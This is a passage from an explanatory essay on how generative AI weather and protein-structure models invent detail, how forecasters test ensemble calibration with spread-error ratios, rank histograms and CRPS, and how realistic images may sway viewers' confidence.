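The main warning to users is a confidence score called pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how well a predicted structure would agree with an experimental one. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* (2025) describes how that agreement is measured. For pairs of atoms within 15 ångströms of each other in the experimental structure (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), it is the share of distances that the prediction matches to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, averaged over the four limits. A separate part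 of AlphaFold 3 learns to predict this result for each atom. Software can colour the structure by score, from orange below 50 to blue above 90. According to EMBL-EBI, invented regions usually score well below 50, so a biologist who sees a neat orange helix has reason to distrust it.

Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, tested both models on 78 artificial proteins, each made of a random sequence repeated ten times. AlphaFold 3 predicted a regular coiled structure called a β-solenoid for 44 of them, and AlphaFold 2 for 32. These structures are doubtful, and AlphaFold 3's lower confidence scores were a better warning of that. Its scores averaged 60.9, against 76.7 for AlphaFold 2, and only two of its structures scored above 80, against 16 for AlphaFold 2.

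The warning is weaker for natural proteins. *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3* (Mehdiabadi, Del Conte et al., 2025) compared methods for finding disordered regions in 319 proteins. AlphaFold 3's confidence score ranked 13th and AlphaFold 2's 11th, and AlphaFold 3 often gave higher scores where AlphaFold 2 had given low ones.

Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, classed 22% of the amino acids in 72 highly disordered proteins as hallucinated. That figure probably overstates the danger, because the researchers treated every confidence score above 70 as a prediction of order and also counted regions that have a stable shape but received low scores. Those low scores were too cautious, but they did not involve invented structure.

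They also found that repeated runs with different random numbers gave nearly the same scores. Abramson and colleagues likewise report that repeated runs don't reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. A biologist therefore has to rely mainly on the confidence score, while a forecaster can look for uncertainty in the spread of an ensemble.

AlphaFold 2's errors complicate Rathkopf's third condition. *Fold or flop* (2026) reports that for some groups of proteins, AlphaFold 2 predicted ordered structure, mostly long helices, in up to 80% of the parts that experiments found to be disordered. AlphaFold 2 returns a single answer without sampling, so these errors arguably fall outside Rathkopf's definition, although they could mislead a biologist just as much. The same applies to errors from a deterministic weather network that developers have sharpened.

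### Three kinds of realism

Ben-Bouallègue separates three things that people may mean when they call a forecast realistic:

- **Functional realism** is closeness to what happened on a particular occasion. Forecasters measure it by scoring each forecast against the observation.
- **Structural realism** is statistical likeness. Over many cases, the forecasts have the same average, variability and amount of fine detail as the observations.
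- **Physical realism** is compatibility with what scientists know about the atmosphere. Forecasters test it by looking for features that the laws of physics rule out.

A forecast that always matched the observations would be close to them, statistically like them, and physically possible. One with perfect statistical likeness could still be wrong on any given day, but it would always show something that could have been observed. Ben-Bouallègue calls such a forecast a "counterfactual" of the observation. A physically possible forecast is not necessarily close to the observations or statistically like them.

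The rain band example shows how the three can differ. The table compares four ways of forecasting the band over many days, with rain equally likely at A or B. The rule that exactly one place gets rain is treated as a law of physics. The error is the squared error summed over the two places.

| Forecast | Average error | Same statistics as the real rain? | Physically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band at A or B, chosen at random each day | 100 | Yes | Yes |
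| Band always at A | 100 | No, A is wet every day | Yes |
| Bands at both A and B | 100 | No, both are wet every day | No |
| 5 mm/h at both | 50 | No, heavy rain never appears | No |

The random band has the second and third kinds of realism but lacks the first, because it is in the wrong place on half the days. Its average squared error is no lower than that of a model that draws an impossible second band. A low error on a single day doesn't show that a map is possible either. If rain falls at A, a map with 10 mm/h there and −0.1 mm/h at B has an error of only 0.01, even though rainfall can't be negative.

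For this reason, Ben-Bouallègue expects ordinary scores to miss most hallucinations and recommends that experts review individual forecasts. Researchers still debate whether physical realism can be quantified in a way that allows fair comparison between models.

The three checks also become possible at different times. Forecasters can measure closeness only after the event, and statistical likeness only over many forecasts. They can look for physical impossibilities as soon as a map appears, but a map that passes may still show an outcome with a one-in-a-hundred chance.

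## Do generated ensembles carry the right amount of uncertainty?

An ensemble member that shows a rare storm is not an error if such storms appear in the ensemble as often as they occur in reality. To check this, meteorologists have to compare hundreds of forecasts with the weather that followed. By the usual measures, the best generative weather models do at least as well as physics-based ensembles for large weather systems several days ahead. They do worse on fine detail, and some downscaling models are badly overconfident.

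### How forecasters test an ensemble

One test compares the spread with the typical error of the ensemble mean. In a perfect ensemble, the spread equals the lowest typical error that any forecast could achieve. But a mean of only M members still contains some chance error. Its squared error is 1 + 1/M times the minimum, so its typical error is slightly larger than the spread. Price and colleagues therefore use

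spread-error ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread ÷ error,

where the error is the root mean squared error of the ensemble mean. A perfect ensemble scores 1, and an underdispersed one scores less. The correction for ensemble size adds 1% to the ratio for 50 members and 6% for eight.

In the rain band example, the mean of a large ensemble is always wrong by 5 mm/h at A and the spread there is also 5 mm/h, so the ratio of spread to error is 1. A model that drew the band over A in every member would have no spread and a ratio of zero. Single maps from these two models have the same average squared error, but the models have different ratios.

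An ensemble can have a good ratio and still be faulty, because the ratio is an average over many days. An ensemble with the same spread every day could score 1 without showing which days are more uncertain. Bias also lowers the ratio, so an ensemble that is always 2 mm/h too wet scores below 1 even when its members vary by the right amount.

A rank histogram gives more detail. Forecasters sort the members' values at a place from lowest to highest and note where the observed value falls among them. Nine members create ten slots. If the ensemble is perfect, the observation lands in each slot equally often, and a chart of the counts is flat. If the ensemble is too narrow, observations pile up in the two end slots and the chart is U-shaped. If it is too wide, the chart bulges in the middle.

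Even with a perfect ensemble of 31 members, the observation should exceed the highest member in one forecast out of 32. So the Lisbon heatwave of July 2022, which was hotter than all 31 members of the US ensemble, doesn't by itself show that the ensemble was too narrow.

A reliability diagram compares forecast probabilities with how often the event occurred. For each probability of heavy rain, such as 40%, forecasters collect every case in which the ensemble gave that probability and plot how often heavy rain followed. The points lie on the diagonal for a calibrated ensemble. An underdispersed ensemble gives high probabilities that are too high and low ones that are too low. But reliability alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day would also lie on the diagonal.

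The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards a forecast for being both calibrated and as narrow as the weather allows. If y is the observed value, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between the members and the observation. The second subtracts half the average distance between the members, which reduces the penalty a wide ensemble gets when its members miss. The table gives the CRPS in mm/h for four forecasts of the rain at A.

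| Forecast for A | Rain falls at A | A stays dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members: 10 mm/h in five, 0 in five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ten members: 10 mm/h in nine, 0 in one | 0.1 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| One sharp map: 10 mm/h | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Blurred map: 5 mm/h | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For the ensemble in the first row, half the members are wrong by 10 mm/h whatever happens, so the first term is 5. Two random draws differ by 10 mm/h half the time, so the second term is half of 5, and the score is 2.5. No forecast of this event can average less. For a single map, the second term is zero, so the CRPS is the absolute error. The sharp map and the blurred one therefore both average 5, although squared error favoured the blurred one. The overconfident ensemble in the second row scores almost perfectly when it rains at A but much worse when A stays dry.

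### GenCast against ECMWF's ensemble

Price and colleagues tested GenCast on 2019, a year they had left out of its training data, and gave GenCast and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble 50 members each. GenCast had a better CRPS, by a statistically significant margin, on 97.4% of the 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and on 99.8% of those beyond 36 hours. The largest gains, of 10% to 30%, were often in the first three to five days, for surface weather and for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere.

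A model can get a better CRPS by being more accurate without being better calibrated, so the researchers checked calibration separately. GenCast's spread-error ratios were usually close to 1 and its rank histograms tended to be flat, so it was at least as well calibrated as ECMWF's ensemble. The researchers also built an ensemble from GraphCast, the deterministic network, by varying its starting data. That ensemble was consistently overconfident, with ratios below 1 and U-shaped histograms, and it beat ECMWF's on only 27% of the combinations. GenCast worked fairly well even when every member started from the same data, so much of its spread came from the random noise in each forecast step.

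The paper also estimates how much a decision-maker would save by using each forecast. One case involved next-day forecasts of a temperature that occurs about once in seven years, where preparing cost a twentieth of the loss from being unprepared. GenCast's forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as ECMWF's, measured against relying on long-run averages. But the calculation lets users act at whichever probability would have worked best in the test year, so a model that always gave half the true probability could score as well as a calibrated one. The result shows that GenCast was better at separating dangerous days from ordinary ones. It doesn't show whether events that GenCast gave a 5% chance happened 5% of the time.

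These comparisons are now mostly of historical interest. ECMWF halved the grid spacing of its physics-based ensemble in mid-2023, so the version GenCast was compared with was out of date before the paper appeared. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (Zhou, Wikner and colleagues, 2026) counts two later models, ECMWF's network trained on the CRPS and Google DeepMind's FGN, among the state of the art. WeatherNext 3 and the upgraded AIFS ENS are newer still. GenCast still matters here because outside researchers have examined its ensembles closely.

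### Wind patterns that look like noise

An ensemble can do well on all of these tests and still vary in the wrong way. *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast's forecasts throughout 2021 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and single high-resolution forecast. It measured the energy of the wind at 300 hPa, about 9 km up, where the jet stream blows, then split that energy by the size of the wind patterns and followed each size for up to ten days.

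The spread among GenCast's members grew much as errors do in the real atmosphere for highs, lows and typhoons, but too weakly for planet-sized waves. Patterns smaller than about 400 km did not behave like weather. The energy in GenCast's smallest patterns drifted upwards as the forecast went on, whereas in the physics-based models it drains away. From the first forecast step, GenCast's spectrum (the energy at each size) was also flat at the smallest sizes, which is typical of random noise.

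A second check gave a similar result. The researchers split the wind into a part that swirls and a part that spreads out or converges. In the real atmosphere these parts differ in strength at certain scales, but in GenCast's small patterns they were equally strong, as they are in pure noise. On maps of how sharply the wind changes from place to place, the physics-based forecasts showed thin, crisp edges along the jet stream, while GenCast's forecast had a texture that *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an account of the study on a Springer Nature site, compares to static on an old television.

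Kim and colleagues found the same small-scale pattern in several versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS. The lead author, Hisu Kim, suspects that the pattern comes from the noise used to build the ensemble. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) give this explanation some support in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. They compared the wind at 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up, in 50-member ensembles from four AI models and from ECMWF's physics-based model.

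- **GenCast and AIFS ENS** gained energy in small patterns over the forecast. Both start from noise that is independent from point to point.
- **FourCastNet 3**, Nvidia's model, showed no clear gain or loss at most small scales. Its noise is correlated between neighbouring points.
- **NeuralGCM**, a Google model that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a network for the rest, lost small-scale energy, as it should. But it had too little of it to begin with in patterns smaller than about 570 km.

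The four models differ in many ways besides their noise, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. It also uses one set of five-day forecasts, all started on 26 June 2021, and the first version of AIFS ENS.

The two studies disagree on one point. Chen and colleagues found that small-scale energy in GenCast and AIFS ENS stayed close to what theory predicts, with no plateau. The different heights may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues also averaged all forecasts onto a grid of about 110 km before measuring them, which removes the smallest patterns. In both studies, though, small-scale energy grew in GenCast when it should have shrunk.

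Chen and colleagues found that, for patterns about 400 km across, GenCast's members differed from each other by about as much as the members of ECMWF's ensemble. In both ensembles, these differences had already grown as large as they could get. GenCast therefore had roughly the right amount of spread at small scales, even if the patterns themselves were wrong.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) gave each ensemble member starting data that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and kept GenCast's random noise the same for all members. In a physics-based model, the differences between members after 12 hours were concentrated where it rained. In GenCast, they looked like noise scattered evenly over the map.

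This experiment was designed to study the butterfly effect rather than daily forecasting. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if the errors in the starting data fell to about a tenth of their present size. In the experiment, differences grew at similar rates in the AI and physics-based models from about 48 hours on.

### Why ordinary scores don't show the noise

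Forecasters usually calculate the CRPS, the spread-error ratio and the rank histogram at each grid point separately, then average the results. Calculated this way, these measures don't account for how neighbouring points relate, so they can't show whether an ensemble member makes sense as a map.

The ten rain band maps show how much this can hide. Suppose someone randomly shuffles the ten values for B among the maps. Each place still has rain in five of the ten maps, and the ensemble mean, spread and CRPS at A and at B don't change. But on average, five of the maps now show rain at both places or at neither, which can't happen. An authority that counted the shuffled maps would keep two pump crews ready in case both places flooded, or keep none ready.

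The same holds on a global grid. Shuffling the 50 members' values separately at each of GenCast's roughly one million grid points would not change any of these scores, but it would make every map look like random noise.

The scores also miss small-scale noise because small wind patterns contain little of the wind's energy. Above the surface layer, the energy falls roughly with the cube of the wave number, the number of waves that fit around the Earth. If that held at every size below 4,000 km, patterns smaller than 400 km would contain about 1% of the energy, and errors in them would barely change an average over the whole wind field. This is a good reason to trust the scores for large weather systems, but the small patterns make up most of what someone sees when zooming in on one region of a generated map.

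### Ensembles that are too narrow

Other generative models also fail the ordinary tests. Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution*, trained two diffusion models to refine climate maps from a grid of about 300 km to one of about 28 km. They trained the conditional model on pairs of coarse and fine maps. The other model learned only from fine maps and uses posterior sampling, which steers each result towards the coarse map.

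The researchers tested both models on accurate coarse maps, made by averaging a detailed reconstruction of past weather, and on maps from a fast climate emulator, a neural network that imitates a climate model. The table shows the spread-error ratios.

| Variable | Conditional, accurate input | Posterior sampling, accurate input | Conditional, emulator input | Posterior sampling, emulator input |
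|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| West–east wind | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| North–south wind | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Rain and snow | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Every ratio is well below 1. If temperature errors follow a bell curve, a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes would contain only about 64% at a ratio of 0.56, and about 14% at 0.11. Guan and colleagues conclude that neither model currently gives reliable uncertainty estimates, even though both add realistic fine detail.

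Part of the problem seems to come from the sampling. In the posterior-sampling model, two settings control how strongly each member is pulled towards the coarse map, and a strong pull makes the members alike. The researchers didn't tune these settings systematically. Another part comes from the emulator's errors, such as being too warm over land. All members for a given moment start from the same coarse map, so they share its errors, and adding different fine detail to each can't represent those errors.

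The failure is easy to misread on a chart. When the researchers plotted averages for each latitude with a shaded band for the spread, the posterior-sampling model had a much narrower band than the conditional model. They warn that the narrower band doesn't mean the model's results are more certain.

Zhou and colleagues tested several kinds of generative model on two fluid-flow problems and a simulated global climate, using the same network design and training budget for each. They used eight ensemble members and didn't correct for ensemble size, so even a perfect ensemble would score at most about 0.94. In one of the fluid problems, a diffusion model that added fresh noise in each of 100 small steps scored 0.94. A version with the same training objective that took ten steps and added no fresh noise scored only 0.36, because its samples, though also detailed, were far too similar to each other.

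For another diffusion model, adding fresh noise raised the ratio from 0.84 to 0.92 in one fluid problem but made little difference in the other. Still, the results show that the spread depends on how the developers draw the samples as well as on what the network has learned.

### The right size of error, but not the place

An ensemble can have the right total spread and still not show where the forecast is likely to be wrong. Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting*, tested this on rain over Belgium, in a 320 km square with a 1 km radar grid. They picked ten cases of steady, widespread rain and ten of showers, and made 50-member forecasts with two nowcasting systems, which forecast the next few hours from recent radar images:

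- **STEPS** is an established method without a neural network. It moves the latest radar image along the direction the rain has been travelling and adds random changes at each scale.
- **LDCast** is a diffusion model that generates a sequence of future rain maps. The researchers used it as its developers had trained it, without retraining it for Belgium.

Both systems estimated the size of their errors well. For patterns larger than about 5 km, the variance of the members was close to the squared error of the ensemble mean. LDCast's spread was slightly too narrow, except in showers, where it was too wide at the larger scales. STEPS's spread was too narrow in steady rain at first but became well calibrated later. Below 5 km, both spreads looked too narrow, but the researchers attribute this to noise in the radar images and don't count it against either system.

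To test whether ensemble members departed from the ensemble mean in the right places, the researchers built fake ensembles with departures in random places. They shuffled each member's pixels, then adjusted the result until it had the same rain amounts as the original and the same mix of large and small departures from the mean. The fake ensembles kept the original mean, so they still had its information about where the rain was.

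The researchers then measured how much of the real error they could reproduce by combining the members' departures from the mean. They also used a score that compares forecast and observed rain over neighbourhoods of different sizes. On both measures, the fake ensembles did almost as well as the real ones. For STEPS and LDCast, the members contained hardly any information about where the errors were beyond what was in the mean.

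Such an ensemble might correctly indicate that the rain forecast for a province will be off by about 3 mm/h in places, but not whether those places are in the north or the south. STEPS, which doesn't use AI, has the same weakness. Retraining LDCast on Belgian data might help, but the researchers don't expect huge improvements, because an earlier study found that the model's overall scores were only slightly worse outside its training region. The researchers also expect many weather services to use such models without retraining. Twenty cases are a small sample, and other generative models might do better.

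The study also notes that when rain could have moved in from beyond the edge of the radar image, STEPS leaves those pixels blank, so a forecaster can see that the information is missing. LDCast fills them with invented rain that looks like the rest of the forecast.

### Where the spread can be trusted

For global models, the evidence is strongest for weather systems roughly 1,000 to 4,000 km across. GenCast's wind looks like noise at scales below 400 km, but its grid points are less than 30 km apart, so its maps contain features more than ten times smaller than that limit. A forecaster can reasonably use its members to judge where a low-pressure system may be in five days, but not the ripples inside it. The smallest scale at which the spread can be trusted depends on the model. LDCast's spread matched the size of its errors down to about 5 km, though only for the short period that a nowcast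 covers.

Generated ensembles may be too narrow in the first day or two of a forecast. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated climate, most of the generative models had this fault at short lead times, but tests on real weather can hide it. Price and colleagues followed standard practice and scored each forecast against a single analysis, as if that analysis were the exact truth. They point out that this favours ensembles that are too narrow at short lead times. At a lead time near zero, an ensemble would get the best possible score if every member matched the analysis exactly, even though the analysis itself is uncertain. A 12-hour forecast with a spread-error ratio of 1 could therefore still be somewhat overconfident.

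The evidence that generated ensembles have the right spread is strongest for large-scale wind, temperature and pressure about two to ten days ahead. It comes from GenCast's own tests and, for wind at the scale of storms, from Kim and colleagues' year of forecasts. There is less evidence for longer forecasts. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, compared GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for Cyclone Tauktae in May 2021. GenCast's uncertainty was reasonable a few days ahead, but by day 15 the two ensembles differed in how they distributed energy and spread across scales. One cyclone isn't enough to tell which ensemble was closer to the truth.

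The evidence that generated ensembles carry the right amount of uncertainty is weaker for rain than for temperature, wind or pressure. Price and colleagues left rain out of GenCast's headline results because they didn't trust the rain data in the reconstruction they used as truth. Guan and colleagues' models, when given accurate input, were most overconfident about rain and snow. The Belgian nowcasts did better on the size of errors, but they cover small areas and short periods. Before relying on a 40% chance of heavy rain from a generated ensemble, a user would need a reliability diagram for rain in that region and at that lead time.

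## Do viewers take a realistic picture for a confident one?

Researchers have barely studied this question. A generative model can draw a storm 15 days ahead as sharply as one due tomorrow, so anyone who takes sharpness for confidence will be far too sure of the long-range map. In 2025, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues warned that a single sharp image could "instill unwarranted confidence" in its users. They called urgently for studies of the effect, especially on forecasters and others who may base critical decisions on such images. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study.

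This concern predates today's diffusion models. *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (2021) lists as an important question how forecasters would respond to pictures that look overwhelmingly realistic but may be less accurate than they appear. The paper deals partly with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier type of image generator in which one network makes pictures and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers have often evaluated AI weather models statistically, and Bonte and colleagues, who compared two rain nowcasting systems over Belgium, note that researchers haven't looked closely enough at how useful generated ensembles are in operational work.

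Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment, using the rain band that is equally likely to hit A or B. They would show one group a single sharp map with the band over A, a second group the blurred map, and a third group all ten maps, then ask everyone for the chance of heavy rain at A. The forecast supports an answer of 50%. If the single-map group answered 80% on average and the ten-map group answered 50%, the single map would have made people overconfident. A fourth group would need to see a plain sketch of the band over A, because any picture of one outcome may lead people to expect that outcome. Comparing this group's answers with those of the single-map group would show how much the realism adds.

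The experiments closest to this question measured how well people read realistic displays, which maps they prefer, what they would do after seeing a photograph, and whether they believe a headline.

### Naive realism

Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, gave that name to "misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays". In a series of studies of tactical displays for the US Navy, the two psychologists had repeatedly found that users preferred the more realistic display and expected to do better with it, but did worse.

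In one set of tests, users saw ships and aircraft as either small, realistic 3-D models or abstract military symbols. They liked the models and expected them to help, but they identified the objects better from the symbols when tested on naming, memory and visual search. Real aircraft look much alike, while the symbols are designed to be easy to tell apart.

Realistic 3-D scenes also misled people about distance. In such a scene, depth shrinks with distance much faster than width does, but people assume both shrink at the same rate, so they underestimate distances towards the back. Smallman and two colleagues found this error in 71% of the line drawings by a large sample of psychology students.

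In other tests, users watching a busy display for changes sometimes noticed them little better than chance, yet were confident that they could spot them. A plain table listing the changes cut response times by as much as 80% and eliminated misses. Many participants expected more from an instant replay, which showed recent events again at high speed. But users did worse with the replay than with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones.

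Smallman and St. John attribute the pattern to a mistaken sense of how vision works. The brain samples only a little of any scene and fills in the rest, but seeing feels easy, accurate and complete, so people assume that a display that resembles the world will show them the whole truth about it.

The ships in these displays were really there, though. Users trusted their own perception too much, and nobody asked them how far they trusted the data behind the display. A person can correctly read the position of a generated rain band off a map and still not know that the band had only a 50% chance of being there. The Navy studies didn't measure overconfidence in generated maps, but they make it plausible, since users failed to notice what a realistic display left out.

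In *Is simpler always better?*, a study of how people judge directions in a space, Stevens and Carlson note that more detail sometimes helps people and sometimes overloads them.

### Which weather maps people choose

Hegarty, Smallman and Stull (2012), in *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays*, applied the idea to weather maps. In their first experiment, undergraduates answered questions using maps with varying amounts of task-irrelevant information, and also judged which maps would work best. The irrelevant information made them slower and less accurate. Even so, they favored the complex, more realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. In a second experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked more often at both relevant and irrelevant areas when the maps were realistic.

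The third experiment compared students with experienced meteorologists. The meteorologists were just as likely as the students to prefer maps with realistic geography, and more likely to add weather variables they didn't need. Both groups were slower and less accurate with the complex maps. Expertise evidently doesn't remove the preference for realistic maps, which matters because forecasters will be among the main users of generated maps.

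A third is still a minority of choices, and forecasters may have good reasons for wanting more on a map. In the Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More*, Hegarty suggests that a forecaster may take longer to judge one variable on a complex map but understand the weather better, and so predict the next day's weather more accurately. The experiment measured only judgments of a single variable.

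The extra detail in Hegarty and colleagues' maps also differed from the detail a generative model adds. Terrain on a weather map is irrelevant to some questions, but it is correct. In a generated rain map, the fine detail is the rain itself, and it is random wherever the input doesn't determine it. Their participants could ignore the distracting parts of a map if they knew which parts mattered. Someone looking at a single generated map can't tell which details are random, so the effect could well be stronger there. It could also be weaker if forecasters habitually treat every model map as one possibility.

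Work of this kind may have been slow to reach AI forecasting because it comes from another field. Padilla, Hegarty and colleagues (2018) observe in their review, *Decision making with visualizations*, that researchers rarely share findings about visual displays across disciplines.

### Photographs as proof

Photographs may persuade people for a different reason. *The Proof is in the Picture* (Rickard, Schuldt and colleagues, 2017) uses a distinction from advertising research between iconic and indexical images. An iconic image, such as a map, resembles or stands for its subject. An indexical image, such as a photograph, is a physical trace of its subject, so people treat it as proof that the subject existed. Forecasters can't photograph a storm that hasn't happened, so they usually have to use maps.

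In April 2015 the researchers tested how much difference this makes by giving 1,052 residents of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut an online forecast for an invented storm, "Hurricane Pat". They randomly assigned each participant to see the text with a photograph of a house swamped by storm surge, a map of projected surge, or no image. Participants then rated the risk and wrote what they thought they would do. The risk score, from 1 to 30, multiplies how likely they thought harm was by how serious they thought it would be.

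| Measure | Photograph | Map | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned evacuating | 43.1% | 23.9% | 27.2% |
| Risk score, everyone | 20.40 | 19.49 | 19.34 |
| Risk score, little experience of hurricanes | 20.61 | 19.05 | 18.44 |
| Risk score, much experience of hurricanes | 20.11 | 20.82 | 20.73 |

The photograph strongly affected what people said they would do. Its effect on perceived risk was small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation, and appeared only among people with little experience of hurricanes. The map did no better than plain text on either measure.

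Participants also rated how believable the forecast was, and those ratings didn't differ between the three groups. So the photograph made many people more inclined to leave without making them believe the forecast more. This is some evidence against the idea that a realistic picture works by raising confidence. The picture may instead make the harm easier to imagine. The risk score can't show which explanation is right, because a higher score could mean that people thought harm was more likely, more serious, or both.

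The study had other limits. The researchers used one photograph and one map, which differed in much besides realism, since the photograph showed a single house and the map showed a coastline. The caption also said that the photograph was from Hurricane Irene, in 2011, so participants had no reason to think it showed the coming storm. A generated image of the predicted flood might have a stronger effect.

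Rickard and colleagues also describe a study by Eosco (2014) that did measure certainty. Eosco recorded viewers' reactions during live television coverage of a tornado and found that video of tornadoes led to higher judgments of certainty than radar images did. Those judgments were reasonable, because video of a tornado is good evidence that there is one. But a generated forecast can look like a photograph or radar image of something that has not happened yet.

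*Photographic Visualization of Weather Forecasts with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes a system that alters a current webcam photograph to match the forecast for the coming hours. The developers wanted no visible break between observation and forecast, and they largely succeeded. Users did little better than guessing when they tried to tell real images from generated ones, and the images matched the forecast's sky, ground and light in at least 89% of the cases examined.

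These results concern realism and agreement with the forecast. If the forecast was wrong, a picture could match it perfectly and still be wrong about the weather. The developers didn't test how likely users thought the pictured weather was. But a seamless sequence gives users no visual cue to where the observations end, so any sense that the forecast is becoming less certain has to come from something else, such as a time stamp. Generated flood scenes also look like photographs, often with no forecast behind them.

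### Realistic images and false headlines

Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, studied images that people did take as evidence about events. They showed 212 US adults 40 images, each paired with a headline, on topics including natural disasters and accidents. Half were AI-generated images with false headlines, and half were real photographs with true ones. For each pair, participants rated the image's realism, then saw the headline and rated how much evidence the image gave for it. Later they rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10.

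Belief in a false headline was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of rated realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence. On average, participants believed true headlines only 0.67 points more than false ones (4.81 against 4.14), so the gap in belief associated with a two-point difference in realism was about as large as the gap between true and false headlines.

This doesn't establish that realism caused the belief, because participants rated realism themselves and the researchers didn't assign it at random. The headline can't have influenced the rating, since participants hadn't seen it yet, but the content of the picture could have. An outlandish event tends to look unreal in a picture, and a headline about it is hard to believe, however well the image generator draws the event. A stronger experiment would show the same event at several levels of realism and randomly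 assign participants to them.

The researchers did find a small benefit from looking closely at the images. A separate group of 150 people, who rated the headlines without first rating the images, believed the false ones slightly more (4.41 against 4.14). Both groups believed the true headlines equally. The difference for false headlines was barely statistically significant, and the researchers call it preliminary.

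Corrections worked much better. After participants read that a headline was false, their average belief in it fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the image's realism no longer predicted belief. Corrections are harder to apply to forecasts, because nobody can tell the public on Tuesday that a map of Thursday's rain is false. Forecasters can say that the map has a 50% chance of being right, but no one has tested whether this removes the effect of a realistic image as completely as the word "false" did.

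### The forecasters who preferred a generative model

Only one of the studies here, *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021), showed generated forecast maps to working forecasters. It introduced DGMR, a GAN that DeepMind built with the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. DGMR takes the last 20 minutes of radar images and generates rain maps for the next 90 minutes on a 1 km grid.

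The researchers recruited 56 meteorologists from the Met Office's 24-hour operational centre, all of whom interpret forecasts and prepare guidance or warnings. After three practice rounds, each meteorologist ranked forecasts by "accuracy and value" for a different set of 20 rain events from 2019, ten with medium rain (above 5 mm/h) and ten with heavy rain (above 10 mm/h). For each event, they saw the starting radar image, the radar images from 30, 60 and 90 minutes later, and one forecast from each of three systems. The researchers hid the systems' names and shuffled their order.

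DGMR's two rivals were quite different from each other:

- PySTEPS is a version of STEPS, the method without a neural network from the Belgian comparison. Its maps have as much fine detail as real radar images.
- The axial attention model is a neural network that gives probabilities for different rain rates at each grid point. The researchers showed the most likely value at each point. The result looked blurred and blocky, with an effective resolution of 16 km after 90 minutes.

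The meteorologists ranked DGMR first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain cases. They also ranked forecasts for three difficult events that the Met Office's chief meteorologist had chosen. DGMR was ranked first by 93% of them for an outbreak of intense showers over eastern Scotland and by 73% for a decaying front.

None of this is evidence that the meteorologists were overconfident. They could see what had happened, so they were judging how close each map came to a known result and had no uncertainty to estimate. A ranking is also relative, so a forecaster could put DGMR first among three systems and still think, before the event, that its map had only a 30% chance of being right. And since the researchers showed one map from each system, the meteorologists couldn't compare how much each system's maps varied.

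Because of the same features, the study can't show that forecasters are immune. Ravuri and colleagues write that the meteorologists "were not swayed by the visual realism" and made deliberate judgments of location, extent, motion and intensity, but their evidence is interviews with ten of the participants. People can report the reasons they are aware of, but the users in the Navy studies also had reasons for preferring displays that made them perform worse. Some comments did concern appearance. Meteorologists called the axial attention maps "too bland" and "unrealistic", and one praised DGMR for showing more detail than they were used to.

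The comparison with PySTEPS is better evidence for the researchers' view. PySTEPS's maps were also sharp, but the meteorologists found that they put rain in the wrong places and made it too heavy, so sharpness alone doesn't explain why DGMR won. Meteorologists who sometimes ranked a rival first also gave specific reasons, such as DGMR's tendency to weaken heavy rain by 90 minutes into the forecast and its trouble with isolated showers.

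The forecast scores are consistent with either view. The three systems had similar CRPS values at single grid points, but the axial attention model did worse over larger areas. Ravuri and colleagues conclude that standard scores miss qualities that experts value, but the experts may have judged the forecasts partly on how realistic they looked. A version of the study in which meteorologists stated probabilities before seeing the outcome would help separate these explanations.

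The study also used DGMR's uncorrected forecasts. In a second version, the developers doubled the standard deviation of the random noise and multiplied the radar input for each ensemble member by a random factor. These changes made the members more varied and improved the reliability diagrams and rank histograms, the standard checks of calibration. The meteorologists therefore thought highly of the less reliable version. They could not have known this, because a single map looks equally sharp whether or not its ensemble is calibrated.

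### Public distrust of AI forecasts

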